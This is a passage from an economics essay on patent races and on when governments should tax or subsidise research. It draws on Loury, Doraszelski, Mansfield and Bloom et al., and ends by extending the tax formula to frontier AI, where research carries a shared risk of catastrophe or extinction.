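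This suggests a test that doesn't require estimating V. If a firm works harder when its rival does, losing must be worse for it than continuing to race, so there is business stealing to tax. If it cuts its effort instead, its rival's success must leave it better off. Doraszelski proves that the test works in his model, where firms pay for research as they go. It fails in Loury's model, where firms pay up front and cut back when a new rival arrives, even though losing leaves them with nothing.

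### Taxing effort or taxing the winner

The tax has to be higher if the treasury keeps the revenue. In Doraszelski's winner-take-all race, it rises from about 0.073 to 0.119, or from $37.8 million to $61.7 million in the running example. Keeping the revenue lowers the value of a place in the race, so a firm has less to lose when the race ends and is more eager to end it. A higher tax is then needed to slow the firm down. A subsidy also has to be higher if the treasury pays for it instead of collecting the money from the firms. Under free imitation, it rises from 0.064 to 0.111.

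The treasury could get the same result by taxing the winner instead of effort. A firm working at rate x has a chance of about x of winning the prize P in the coming year, so its expected gain is xP. It pays tx in tax on effort, which leaves x(P − t), the same as if effort were untaxed and the prize were smaller by t. Cutting 0.119 from a prize of 0.231 leaves 0.112, which matches Doraszelski's finding that a reward of 0.1122 for the winner and nothing for the loser produces the best effort.

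This equivalence is useful because a government can identify the winner of a patent race far more easily than it can measure every firm's effort. A shorter patent would also work, because it reduces the winner's profit. Customers gain at least as much as the winner loses. If they gain exactly that much, society's total gain is unchanged and the best effort is still 0.085.

Rasmusen (1987) finds the same equivalence among job seekers in *Excessive Productive Search*, a draft he later abandoned. Workers look for a limited supply of good jobs, and anyone who takes one leaves fewer for the rest. A single charge on taking a good job, a continuing charge on searching for one, or a mixture of the two can reduce search to the best level. The charge on taking a job equals the harm done to other searchers, and the charge on searching equals that harm multiplied by the chance of finding a job.

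Both versions involve only one success. When an invention comes in stages, a charge on success can have a different effect from a charge on effort. *Research Races* (Llambias and Murphy, 2026) studies two firms that can work on small improvements or on a radical invention that takes two breakthroughs. A firm that patents the first breakthrough collects a profit but reveals the breakthrough to its rival. The firm pays a fee each time it patents, so if it patents both breakthroughs together, it pays one fee instead of two.

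In a two-stage race, a high patent fee discourages firms from patenting the first breakthrough and abandoning the second. If the second breakthrough is worth little to the firm that makes it, the fee can lead firms to complete the whole invention sooner, and a research subsidy can replace part of the fee. In a one-stage race, by contrast, a patent fee has the same effect as a tax on research.

### A profits tax that changes nothing

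An ordinary profits tax doesn't slow the race if firms can deduct all their research costs. Suppose the government takes a share s of the winner's prize and pays the same share of everyone's research costs through the deduction. The value of a place in a winner-take-all race then satisfies

rV = x[(1 − s)P − V] − aV − (1 − s)c(x)

This is the old equation with the prize and the cost both multiplied by 1 − s, so V shrinks in the same proportion. The condition for the best choice becomes

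(1 − s)c′(x) = (1 − s)(P − V₀)

where V₀ is the value without the tax. The factor 1 − s cancels, and the firm chooses the same x.

With a 25% tax in the running example, the winner keeps $90 million and a dollar of research costs a firm 75 cents, so the government in effect takes a quarter of the prize and bears a quarter of the research costs. The value of a place in the race falls from $33.3 million to $25 million, but each firm's research effort stays at 0.33.

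The loser also has to be able to use the deduction. A large company can deduct the cost of failed research from its other profits, but a start-up with no other income may never get the money back. Without any deductions, the 25% tax would cut the prize to $90 million, and each firm would slow to a rate of 0.25.

Some governments give research more tax relief than a full deduction would. *R&D Tax Incentives* (Inci, 2007) reports that a dollar of research in Canada cost firms between 35 and 50 cents after tax, depending on the firm and the province. A firm that pays 50 cents for a dollar of research and keeps 75 cents of each dollar it wins is subsidized, even though it pays tax on its profits.

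### Making the winner compensate the losers

In *Property Rights and Efficiency in Mating, Racing, and Related Games* (1982), the economist Dale Mortensen proposed that the winner of a race should compensate the losers for what they lose when it wins. This sets L equal to V in the formula, which removes the business stealing term. With this compensation, the government does not need to tax anyone if outsiders gain nothing.

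In the running example, the winner would pay the loser $37.8 million and keep $82.2 million. The firm's gain from winning is then $82.2 million minus the $37.8 million its place in the race was worth, which leaves the $44.3 million that the planner wants it to consider. Doraszelski's paper contains the same arrangement in its own units, with 0.1580 for the winner and 0.0727 for the loser, which add up to the original prize.

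He also shows that many other pairs of rewards produce the best effort, as long as the winner gets 0.1122 plus 0.6304 times what the loser gets. The multiplier is 0.6304 because, at the best rate, each extra dollar promised to the loser makes a place in the race worth 63 cents more. The winner's reward must then rise by 63 cents, or firms will slow down.

Firms can therefore do well or badly in a race that runs at the efficient pace. A place in such a race can be worth as little as $14 million, if the loser gets nothing, or as much as $75.6 million, if the winner keeps the full $120 million and the loser gets $97.8 million. Without any policy, a place in the race is worth $33.3 million. A government could use the more generous rewards to win the firms' support for slower research, but the public would have to pay for them.

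Compensation has a practical weakness because somebody has to decide which firms count as losers. Under Mortensen's arrangement, a firm that registered for the race and did no research could expect about $24 million. That is more than the $20 million cost of the laboratory in the running example, which such a firm would not need. Paying only firms that can prove they were trying would bring back the problem of measuring effort.

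Another way to help losers is to let firms that later make the invention independently share the market with the first. Denicolò and Franzoni (2010) consider this in *On the Winner-Take-All Principle in Innovation Races*. Sharing can turn the race into a waiting game, and it can also pay firms to repeat work that somebody has already finished. The paper finds that winner-take-all is better in a broad set of cases, especially in highly innovative industries. Mortensen's payment avoids the repeated work because the loser gets the money without having to finish the invention.

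### Firms that differ

Avinash Dixit's *A General Model of R & D Competition and Policy* (1988) allows the firms to be unequal. The right policy then balances the benefits that spill over from a firm's research against the crowding it causes for the others. The earlier derivation extends to this case and gives each firm a tax equal to the sum of V − L over its rivals, minus B, so firms with different rivals should pay different rates.

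Suppose that research costs one of the two firms in the running example twice as much as the other. At the best discovery rates, 0.19 for the efficient firm and 0.10 for the inefficient one, a place in the race is worth $47.0 million to the efficient firm and $23.5 million to the inefficient one, if each gets back the tax it pays. The efficient firm should pay $23.5 million per unit of discovery rate, because that is what its rival loses if it succeeds. The inefficient firm should pay $47.0 million per unit, because its success would push out a more valuable competitor. A single rate would be too high for the efficient firm and too low for the inefficient one, but governments might find it hard to defend charging the inefficient firm more.

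Models in which firms do research to cut their production costs also give reasons for both a subsidy and a tax. These are not patent races, since every firm can succeed. Leahy and Neary (1999), in *R&D spillovers and the case for industrial policy in an open economy*, consider two exporters from the same country in different industries, each competing with a foreign firm. Part of the cost saving from one exporter's research spills over to the other, which is a reason for a subsidy. But a firm with lower costs can sell more and make its foreign rival sell less. It therefore spends more on research than the cost saving alone would justify, which is a reason for a tax.

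If demand is a straight line and the two industries are identical, Leahy and Neary's formula recommends a subsidy when more than a third of the saving from research spills over and a tax when less does. They cite spillover estimates of 20% to 50%, so the formula could recommend either. The recommendation assumes that the government has a separate export subsidy to help its firms sell more abroad, so it wants them to choose research only for the savings.

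Inci studies firms that compete in the same market and can learn from one another's research. He finds that the government should subsidise research only when spillovers exceed a threshold, which under his equations is 20% for two firms and 12.5% for five. A tax is therefore more likely to be right in an industry with few firms.

He finds that a research tax can be right even when firms do too little research. Firms with market power also sell too little, and the government in his model corrects this by subsidising their output. Higher sales make cost savings more valuable, so firms do more research. They may then do too much research per unit sold, and the tax corrects that while leaving total research higher than it was before the subsidy.

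### Charging for entry

Too much research per firm and too many firms are separate problems, as Loury found, and they generally need separate remedies.

With the $20 million laboratory in the running example, the best arrangement is one firm working at a rate of 0.22. If the government instead set the right tax for two firms and returned the revenue, a second firm would have even more reason to enter.

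If the treasury keeps the revenue, it needs a tax of $61.7 million to slow two firms to the best rate. A place in a two-firm race is then worth $14 million, which is less than the cost of a laboratory, so the second firm stays out. The remaining firm still pays the tax set for two competing firms and slows to a rate of 0.13. Society loses about $4 million compared with leaving that one firm untaxed.

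An entry fee works better because it doesn't change a firm's incentive to put in effort once it has entered. Any fee between $13.3 million and $42.8 million would keep out the second firm but not the first.

The government may need an entry fee even when it should not tax effort. For example, when two firms are racing and outsiders gain $256 million, a third firm would enter to earn a $1.7 million profit. Its entry would leave society about $9 million worse off, and a $2 million fee would prevent it.

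### When some of the rivals are foreign

A national government may not care about the losses its firms impose on foreign competitors. *The Sensitivity of Strategic and Corrective R&D Policy in Battles for Monopoly* (Bagwell and Staiger, 1992) models an export market that one firm will eventually monopolise. In the model, a government has a reason to subsidise its own firms, because a subsidy helps them win business from foreign rivals. If more than one domestic firm is in the race, the government also has a reason to tax them, because they take business from one another. A subsidy is therefore likely to be attractive only if there are few domestic firms in the race.

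In the running example, when firms pay up front, the case for taxing two domestic firms is far stronger than the case for subsidising one firm against a foreign rival. If one firm were at home and the other abroad, a government that cared only about its own firm would subsidise it by about $4 million per unit of discovery rate to make the foreign firm cut back. The foreign firm would lower its rate by only about 0.05 for each unit the home firm added. If both firms were at home, a small increase in one firm's effort would cost the other about $67 million per unit.

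The national argument for a subsidy also depends on how firms pay for research. If they pay by the year and the loser gets nothing, the foreign firm speeds up when the home firm does. The home government would then do best with a small tax of about $6 million per unit, because slowing its own firm would lead the foreign one to slow down too. A government whose firms are racing a foreign rival therefore needs to know how that rival will respond before concluding that a subsidy is in the national interest.

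The kind of research matters as well. In Bagwell and Staiger's battle for a monopoly, the national reason to subsidise holds whether research improves a firm's expected result or only makes the result more variable. This is probably because only the best result wins, so a firm benefits from a chance of exceptional success and loses little from a worse failure. Their companion paper, *The Sensitivity of Strategic and Corrective R&D Policy in Oligopolistic Industries* (Staiger and Bagwell, 1990), covers industries where several firms stay in business. There, research that only makes costs more variable gives no national reason for a subsidy. The reason to tax several domestic firms also reverses, and the government should subsidise them.

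## Do firms in practice research too much or too little?

Most estimates suggest that firms research too little, which favours a subsidy. Since the 1970s economists have compared the return on research to the firm that pays for it with the return to society, and they usually find that society's return is at least twice as large. These are averages over many firms or innovations, though, and the right tax on a particular race depends on how many rivals are in it and what the losers keep.

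### Counting the gains from single innovations

*Social and Private Rates of Return from Industrial Innovations* (Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues, 1977) was the first study to compare these two rates of return for industry. It covered 17 innovations, most of them routine, in fields from machine tools to household cleaners.

One innovation was a new metal for household appliances. If a metal like this lets appliance makers cut their prices, customers save that amount on every appliance they buy, and the inventor makes a profit too. Mansfield and his colleagues added the savings to the profit, then removed business stealing by subtracting the profit that somebody would otherwise have made on the old metal. They also charged each innovation with a share of the cost of the firm's failed projects, so that they did not understate the cost of the successes.

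Mansfield's team studied 17 innovations, and the median one returned 56% a year to society and 25% to the firm, in the figures that Doraszelski quotes. The National Science Foundation then paid two consultancies to repeat the exercise on 20 innovations each. They found median social returns of 70% and 99%, according to Mansfield in *Microeconomic Policy and Technological Change*. He denied that his own team had chosen only successful innovations. Many of the 17 had earned their firms little or lost them money, and those usually had high social returns too. He still called estimates like these "very frail reeds" on which to base policy.

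A high return on a whole innovation does not prove that firms should have tried harder to make it, because a rival might soon have made it anyway. Mansfield's team checked for this by asking firms who else had been working on the same innovation. Mansfield (1996) recalls in *Estimating Social and Private Returns from Innovations Based on the Advanced Technology* that in most cases nobody had. In one case a rival had also succeeded, so the team counted the social benefit only up to the date of the rival's version.

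So most of the 17 innovations were not developed in races. For a firm with no rival, the business-stealing term in the tax formula is zero, so the formula gives a subsidy whenever outsiders gain anything. The 1977 figures are good evidence for subsidising such firms, but weak evidence about firms with a competitor close behind.

### Separating spillovers from business stealing

One firm's research can help other firms, which learn from it, but it can also hurt them by taking their customers. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separates the two effects using the fact that firms working on similar technology often don't compete for customers. For example, if a car maker and a phone maker both work on batteries, the phone maker can learn from the car maker's research without losing sales to the car maker.

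They used patents to measure how close firms are in technology. If one firm has half its patents in batteries and half in engines, and another has half in batteries and half in screens, their closeness is 0.5 on a scale from zero (no overlap) to one (an identical mix). They measured closeness in the market the same way, using the industries in which each firm makes its sales. For each firm, they then added up all other firms' accumulated research twice, weighting it once by closeness in technology and once by closeness in the market. The two totals differ enough between firms to separate their effects on a firm's market value, patents and productivity.

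*Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) repeated the work with more firms and data up to 2015.

| Study | Evidence | Return to the firm | Return to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mansfield and colleagues | 17 innovations | 25% | 56% |
| Bloom and colleagues | 705 US firms, to 2001 | 20.7% | 55.0% |
| Lucking and colleagues | 1,985 US firms, to 2015 | 13.6% | 57.7% |

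The rows are not quite comparable, because Mansfield's team measured the return on whole innovations, while the two later studies estimate the return on a little more research, which is what a tax or subsidy should depend on.

The 2019 figures come from a short calculation:

Return to the firm = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.043) = 13.6%

Return to society = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7%

The median firm has annual sales of $2.345 for each dollar of accumulated research. Its output rises by 0.015% if it adds 1% to its own research, and by 0.231% if its technological neighbours add 1% to theirs. When a firm's product rivals do 1% more research, the firm loses 0.086% of its market value. Lucking and colleagues assume that half of this loss comes from lower output and half from lower prices, so they use half of the figure, 0.043, for business stealing.

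About 10 percentage points of a firm's 13.6% private return therefore come from business taken from rivals, which is the patent race effect. But spillovers add 54 points for other firms, more than five times as much, so the case for subsidising research is stronger than the case for taxing it. That conclusion would change only if the true spillovers were less than a fifth of the estimate. Counting the whole loss of market value as business stealing, instead of half, would raise the private return to 24%, still less than half of the social return.

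Spillovers are the hardest part to measure. When a technology booms, every firm working on it spends more and becomes more valuable, even if none of them learns anything from the others, so a boom can be mistaken for spillovers. Lucking and colleagues tried to avoid this mistake by using changes in state and federal tax credits, which alter what a firm's neighbours spend whether or not there is a boom. This reduced the estimated effect of neighbours' research on a firm's market value by two thirds, but it did not reduce the effect on productivity, which is the one the calculation uses. The calculation also treats all firms as the same size and equally connected to one another, so 57.7% is much less precise than it looks.

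### Duplication across the whole economy

Firm-level estimates could miss some of the waste, such as the repeated tests of one compound in Tandon's model. Jones and Williams (2000), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, put this kind of duplication into a model of economic growth, along with knowledge spillovers and creative destruction, in which a new product wipes out the profits of an old one. They chose the model's parameters to fit data on research, growth and price markups.

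The model economy usually did too little research. It did too much only when duplication was extremely severe and the interest rate was very high. The interest rate probably matters because much of the benefit of spillovers goes to later researchers, and a high rate makes later benefits count for less.

*Measuring The Social Return To R&D* (Jones and Williams, 1998) estimated that the best amount of research was at least two to four times the actual amount. The growth model that Lucking and colleagues use gives a rough way to convert a rate of return into such a multiple. In that model, spending a larger share of national income on research does not raise the growth rate permanently, so doubling the share halves the return. If research returns 30% and a 10% return would be enough for society, the share should triple.

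Both results are about a whole economy. Duplication could be severe in one industry and hardly affect them.

### Do firms race at all?

Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing To Invest?*, found little sign of patent races in drug discovery, even though the patents are valuable and several companies often look for a treatment for the same disease. They obtained internal data on individual research programmes from ten large drug companies, and found that a company's spending on a type of drug was only weakly correlated with its rivals' spending.

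Newer data show a slightly stronger reaction. Lucking and colleagues found no significant link between a firm's research and its product rivals' research from 1985 to 1994, but a link then appeared and grew. By 2010–2015, when rivals did 10% more research, a firm spent about 0.8% more on research relative to its sales. The average over the whole period is about 0.5%. (The paper's text gives 5.4%, but its coefficient of 0.054 implies a tenth of that.) In the running example, where the loser gets nothing, a 10% rise in one firm's spending leads the other to spend 1.6% more. The typical firm in the data reacts at most half as much.

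By Doraszelski's test, even a small positive reaction means losing is worse than staying in the race, so there is some business stealing to tax. The test assumes the firm is reacting to its rivals, but two firms may also spend more in the same year because both have seen the same opportunity. When Lucking and colleagues used the tax credits to allow for this, the estimate stayed about the same but became less certain.

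The reaction may be weak partly because losers in real industries rarely end up with nothing. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) cites several studies showing that patents give little protection in many industries. Rivals invent around them or ignore them, and inventors often rely on secrecy or a head start instead.

### One race in an economy that does too little research

An economy can do too little research overall and still have races with far too much. Suppose it has five research projects, each with a prize of $120 million for the winner and a benefit of $120 million to outsiders. Four of the projects have one firm each, and two firms race on the fifth. Costs and the interest rate are the same as in the running example.

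| Project | Actual rate per firm | Best rate per firm | Actual spending a year | Best spending a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm alone | 0.22 | 0.34 | $6.3 million | $15.1 million |
| Two firms racing | 0.33 | 0.26 | $28.9 million | $17.3 million |

While all five projects are running, the economy spends about $54 million a year on research when it should spend $78 million. An economist with data on the whole economy would correctly report that it spends 30% too little, even though the two racing firms spend 67% too much.

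The right policy is to pay each firm working alone a subsidy of $27.2 million per unit of discovery rate and to tax each racing firm $16.7 million per unit. If the government paid every firm the subsidy, the racing firms would raise their discovery rates from 0.33 to 0.46, further above the best rate of 0.26.

Business stealing varies between industries. Bloom and colleagues found stronger rivalry effects in drugs than in computer hardware or medical devices. Lucking and colleagues suggest that "me-too" drugs are the reason. These are new drugs that work much like one already on sale, so they can win many of its customers while adding little for patients. This doesn't contradict Cockburn and Henderson, because a company can lose sales to a rival's drug without having raced the rival to develop it.

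Doraszelski points to another kind of waste. Some firms surround an invention with extra patents to stop others from making substitutes or improvements, or build large patent portfolios that keep new firms out. Such research can be profitable and still do more harm than good.

Firms also differ in how well they do research. *Optimal Taxation and R&D Policies* (Akcigit, Hanley and Stantcheva, 2022) finds that the most capable firms get disproportionately more out of each extra dollar, and a government cannot easily tell which firms those are. The paper recommends a subsidy whose rate falls as a firm spends more. It takes the size of the spillovers from Bloom and colleagues, so it isn't independent evidence that research needs a subsidy.

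### What the estimates imply for frontier AI

These figures aren't enough to determine the right tax or subsidy for AI research, because the newest company data in them are from 2015 and the measured social return includes no allowance for a catastrophe. At face value, the averages imply that an extra $1 billion of research brings society about $440 million a year more than it brings the firm. If that research also did more than $440 million a year in expected harm to everyone else, the averages would support a tax instead of a subsidy.

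Spillovers between AI developers look large. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind large language models, and OpenAI used it for its first GPT model a year later. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as the finished version of o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek let anyone download the model and described how R1 was trained. Two examples can't establish how long rivals usually take to catch up, but they show that a leader's advance can reach competitors quickly.

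Mansfield found that the gap between social and private returns was larger for important innovations and for those that rivals could copy cheaply. Major advances in AI probably fit both descriptions, which would favour a subsidy if AI posed no danger.

AI developers are unusual in that their technological neighbours are also their main competitors. In Lucking and colleagues' basic estimates, a firm's market value rises by 3.1% when its technological neighbours do 10% more research, and falls by 0.8% when its product rivals do. In their estimates using the tax credits, the gain is only 1.0% and the loss is still 0.8%. If AI developers resembled these firms, one company's extra research would leave its competitors about as well off as before, and there would be little net business stealing to tax. That is a guess based on other industries, and a company that expects the first highly capable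 AI to take the whole market would not accept it.

The tax depends more on how much a follower earns after catching up than on how quickly it catches up. Suppose the winner in the running example collects all the profit until the follower catches up, and the two then share it. The winner's prize is still worth $120 million and outsiders gain nothing. The case for a tax disappears once the follower gets 36% of the later profit if catching up takes six months, or 42% if it takes two years. Test scores can show when a rival's model has caught up, but the tax depends on how many of the leader's customers then switch to it, and at what price.

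## What does a shared catastrophe add to the tax?

In an ordinary patent race, the greatest harm a firm can do to its rivals is to win. If the research can also cause a disaster, a firm that speeds up endangers its own stake, its rivals' stakes, and people outside the race. The tax then needs two more terms, one for the danger to rivals and one for the danger to people outside the race.

Environmental economists have studied a similar charge. In *Regulating Environmental Threats*, Tsur and Zemel (2006) analysed a "Pigouvian hazard tax" on natural resource use that may trigger an abrupt calamity, such as one from climate change. In a patent race, the firms creating the threat are also competing for a prize.

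### Adding the danger to the formula

Suppose each unit of research effort adds d to the yearly rate of catastrophe, so a firm working at rate x has a chance of about dx of causing one each year. A catastrophe ends the race. Every firm loses its place, worth V, and outsiders lose C compared with the race continuing. The formula and figures below are not a published result, but a calculation on the running example that adds these assumptions to the race with yearly costs.

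With a again standing for the rivals' combined discovery rate, a place in the race is now worth

rV = x(P − V) − a(V − L) − d(x + a)V − c(x) − tx + R

The only new item is d(x + a)V, the danger to the firm's own place from everybody's research. The firm controls just its own part of that, so it chooses the rate at which

c′(x) = P − V − dV − t

The planner also counts what a catastrophe does to the other firms and to outsiders:

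c′(x) = P + (n − 1)L + G − nV − U − d(nV + C)

Subtracting one condition from the other gives the tax:

t = (n − 1)(V − L) + (n − 1)dV + dC − B

The first term is business stealing, as before. The second, (n − 1)dV, is the danger to rivals. It counts only the other n − 1 firms because the firm already takes the danger to itself into account. The term dC is the danger to outsiders, and B is the uncaptured benefit.

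A catastrophe does outsiders an outright harm H and also takes away the prospect they had while the race continued, which was worth U, so C = H + U. U is negative for people who expect nothing from the race except a chance of disaster. They would be better off if the race ended safely, so for them C is less than H.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI companies whose stakes are tied together in this way. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all of them hope to win, but each company counts only its own share of the danger it adds. Gan compares the race with what would be best for the companies jointly, so the comparison leaves out dC and B.

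### A one-in-five chance of disaster

Let d be 0.25. The catastrophe rate is then a quarter of the discovery rate, and the race ends in disaster with a probability of 0.25/1.25, or 20%. The rest of the running example stays the same, with two firms, a prize of $120 million and nothing for the loser.

Without a tax, the danger hardly slows the firms. Putting V = (120x − 130x²)/(0.1 + 2.5x) into the firm's condition, 260x = 120 − 1.25V, gives a rate of 0.329, compared with 0.333 when the research was safe. The danger has two effects that nearly cancel. Each firm has a new reason for caution, since its own research might destroy its place in the race. But that place is worth only $27.5 million, instead of $33.3 million in the safe race, so the firm has less to lose.

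Much greater danger doesn't change this. If d were 4, so that the race ended in disaster 80% of the time, each firm would still work at 0.31, because it can't protect the prize unless its rival is careful too. A firm with no rival would slow from 0.22 to 0.12, because its own care would probably be enough to protect the prize.

This assumes that a firm has nothing to lose except its place in the race. A company with a large existing business would lose that too in a catastrophe, so it would slow down more. Managers who considered the risk to their own lives would also slow down more.

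The best rate depends on how much a catastrophe harms outsiders. From the planner's point of view, the danger reduces the prize by dH, so with two firms the best rate solves

325x² + 26x = (P + G − dH)/10

Suppose a catastrophe costs outsiders $260 million and the invention brings them nothing. The right-hand side is (120 − 65)/10 = 5.5, and the best rate is 0.096. At that rate, a place in the race is worth $30.4 million, and outsiders expect to lose $36.7 million in present value while the race goes on. A catastrophe therefore costs them $223.3 million more than they expected to lose, and a quarter of that is $55.8 million. A success removes that expected loss, so B is $36.7 million even though the invention brings them nothing.

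The table gives the tax for several levels of harm, in millions of dollars. Rounding makes some rows appear not to add up.

| Harm to outsiders from a catastrophe | Best rate per firm | Business stealing | Danger to rivals | Danger to outsiders | Uncaptured benefit | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No danger of catastrophe | 0.17 | 37.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 37.8 |
| 0 | 0.16 | 31.7 | 7.9 | 0 | 0 | 39.7 |
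| 260 | 0.10 | 30.4 | 7.6 | 55.8 | 36.7 | 57.1 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 89.1 | 43.7 | 76.5 |
| 520 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 130 | 0 | 130 |

If only the firms' stakes are in danger, the tax rises by less than $2 million. The danger to rivals adds $7.9 million, but the business-stealing part of the tax falls by $6.1 million because there is less to steal.

When the harm is $260 million, the tax lengthens the average race from 1.2 years to 4.2. The firms gain from this as well as the public. If the government returns the revenue, a place in the race is worth $2.8 million more than without the tax.

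With a harm of $520 million, the best amount of research is none, because each unit of discovery rate brings a prize of $120 million but an expected harm of $130 million. Any tax of $120 million or more would stop both firms, since they would pay at least as much as they could win.

The prize limits how much firms can take from each other. Two firms' places in the race can't together be worth more than the prize, and the danger makes them worth less. (1 + d)V is always below P/2, so in this example business stealing and the danger to rivals together never reach $60 million, however dangerous the research is. The prize doesn't limit dC, because a catastrophe can also harm people who had no stake in the race, and that harm can be thousands of times larger than the prize.

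Large benefits to outsiders lower the right tax. If outsiders gain $256 million from the invention and there is no danger, the right tax is zero. Adding a catastrophe that costs them $260 million raises it to only $12.4 million. Research is worth doing at some speed until the harm reaches about $1.5 billion, four times the combined gain of the winner and outsiders.

### Does slowing down reduce the danger?

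In all of these cases except the last, the tax leaves the chance of disaster at 20%. Less effort slows discovery and disaster in the same proportion, so the tax delays whichever comes first. Delaying a disaster has some value, but a government that wants to make one less likely would have to stop the research altogether.

That follows from the assumption that danger is proportional to effort, but danger could arise in other ways. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between "step hazard" and "state hazard". Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger AI model, whose properties nobody yet knows. State hazard is the danger of keeping a model in use, and it builds up each month. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, so it adds state hazard without changing the step hazard.

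The next table shows how much this matters. In each row, a catastrophe costs outsiders $260 million, the invention brings them nothing, and the untaxed race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. The tax is in millions of dollars per unit of discovery rate.

| How the danger arises | Untaxed rate | Best rate | Tax | Chance of disaster at the best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to effort | 0.33 | 0.10 | 57.1 | 20% |
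| With the square of effort | 0.30 | 0.08 | 61.2 | 7% |
| Once, when the invention arrives | 0.27 | 0.09 | 45.7 | 20% |
| Every year until the invention arrives | 0.36 | 0.43 | −16.8 | 17% |

If danger rises with the square of effort, a firm that doubles its effort quadruples its catastrophe rate. This might be true of a company that skips tests when it hurries. In that case, slowing research makes it safer as well as delaying the result, and the tax cuts the chance of disaster by about two thirds.

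Alternatively, the research may be harmless but the finished invention may have a 20% chance of destroying everything. The firm then risks its own prize, so it slows to 0.27 even without a tax. The tax no longer has a separate term for danger to rivals, because a rival loses its place in the race whether or not the invention is safe. The government could collect the same tax as a $45.7 million fee on release, which the winner would pay before anyone knew whether the invention was safe.

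Liability is another way to charge firms for a danger that appears on release. The economist Joshua Gans finds that, in many scenarios, making firms pay for harm afterwards works better than restricting them beforehand. That seems plausible for ordinary accidents, but a firm ruined by a catastrophe can't pay $260 million, and a large enough catastrophe would leave nobody to collect it.

In the last row, the danger is already present, effort doesn't add to it, and it lasts until somebody succeeds. For example, companies might be running a model that could cause a disaster at any time, with a chance of about 1.5% a month, while racing to invent a method that would make it safe. Each success costs the rival $24.1 million but spares outsiders an expected loss of $40.8 million, so the right policy is a subsidy. If the government instead charged the $57.1 million tax from the first row, the chance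 of disaster would rise from 20% to 39%.

The subsidy is right only if success ends the danger. If the danger continued afterwards, outsiders would gain nothing from an earlier success, and the tax on business stealing would return. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the danger comes from developing the technology, and firms can end it by stopping while keeping the profits from what they have already built. Only the leader's progress adds to the danger, so a charge for adding to it would fall on the leader and not on a firm that was catching up.

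Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, put most of these possibilities into one formula, in which the catastrophe rate depends on the speed of progress raised to some power. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level of technology. If the power is 2, it also quadruples the catastrophe rate, so the total danger doubles. If the power is 1, the total danger stays the same, and if it is zero, the total danger halves.

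Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress usually makes long-term survival more likely, partly because a richer society will spend more on safety. In a December 2025 version of their paper, they add that once any risky technology exists, the safest rate of progress is typically above zero, because staying at a dangerous level of technology for long enough makes a catastrophe certain.

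I don't think this is a strong argument against a tax on AI research. The result is mainly about speeding up all technology together, including vaccines and other protections, while the tax would slow one technology. The 2024 paper has an example in which the chance of survival falls to zero because dangerous technology speeds up while protection improves on its own schedule. The paper also assumes the power instead of estimating it for AI, and the direction of the right policy may depend on it.

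### How much danger can growth justify?

The formula takes the harm to outsiders as given. If the catastrophe is human extinction, outsiders lose everything, and the question is whether any benefit they could get from AI would be worth the risk. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, analyzes this question for a society that makes one decision for everybody.

Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to a typical American, or six times average yearly consumption. One more year of AI therefore brings an expected loss of 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's consumption. It also raises consumption by 10%, so it is worth having. At a 2% risk, the expected loss rises to 12%, which is more than the gain, so society should not start.

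Even at a 1% annual risk of extinction, society should eventually stop running the AI. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to a year's consumption. Once it is worth ten times as much, the expected loss from extinction equals the gain from growth. How soon this happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, which economists call log utility, society should run the AI for 40 years. Over that time, consumption would rise 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance of extinction.

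Many economists think well-being levels off faster than that, which means a coefficient of risk aversion above 1, the value for log utility. At 2 or more, well-being has a ceiling, however much people consume. With a coefficient of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the accumulated risk is 4%. Jones chose the yearly risks for illustration and calls them "completely made up".

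In a second model, society faces a single gamble when it adopts AI. Jones calculates the highest chance of extinction society should accept, which removes the need to guess the yearly risk.

| Risk aversion | Growth rises from 2% to 10% | Consumption becomes infinite at once | Growth rises to 10% and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

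With a coefficient of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk. Longer lives justify much more risk because, unlike extra consumption, they don't lose value as people get richer.

The running example has a 20% chance of disaster. If outsiders' gains and losses were as Jones describes and the prize were small beside them, then at a coefficient of 2, research that only brought faster growth would be far too dangerous. The limit would be a 4.9% chance of disaster, because success would add about 5% to the value of the future, while failure would destroy all of it. If AI also halved the death rate, success would add 41%, and the research would be worth doing at some speed.

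In Jones's model, society can decline the gamble, but racing firms would take it anyway because they barely respond to danger without a tax. When the danger exceeds Jones's limit, the tax has to be high enough to stop them.

People would disagree about where that limit is. With a coefficient of 2 and a risk of 2% a year, an American with average consumption would want the AI shut down at once. Someone who consumes half as much would want to keep it running, because they value a year of life at only two and a half times their yearly consumption. A tax that suited rich countries could therefore seem too high to people in poor ones.

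Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent, close to Jones's figures without medical gains, could be a rational gamble for humanity. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, emphasise spending to avoid the gamble. They find that reducing the risk of extinction is worth paying for even when the risk is low, and that current spending on AI safety is far too small.

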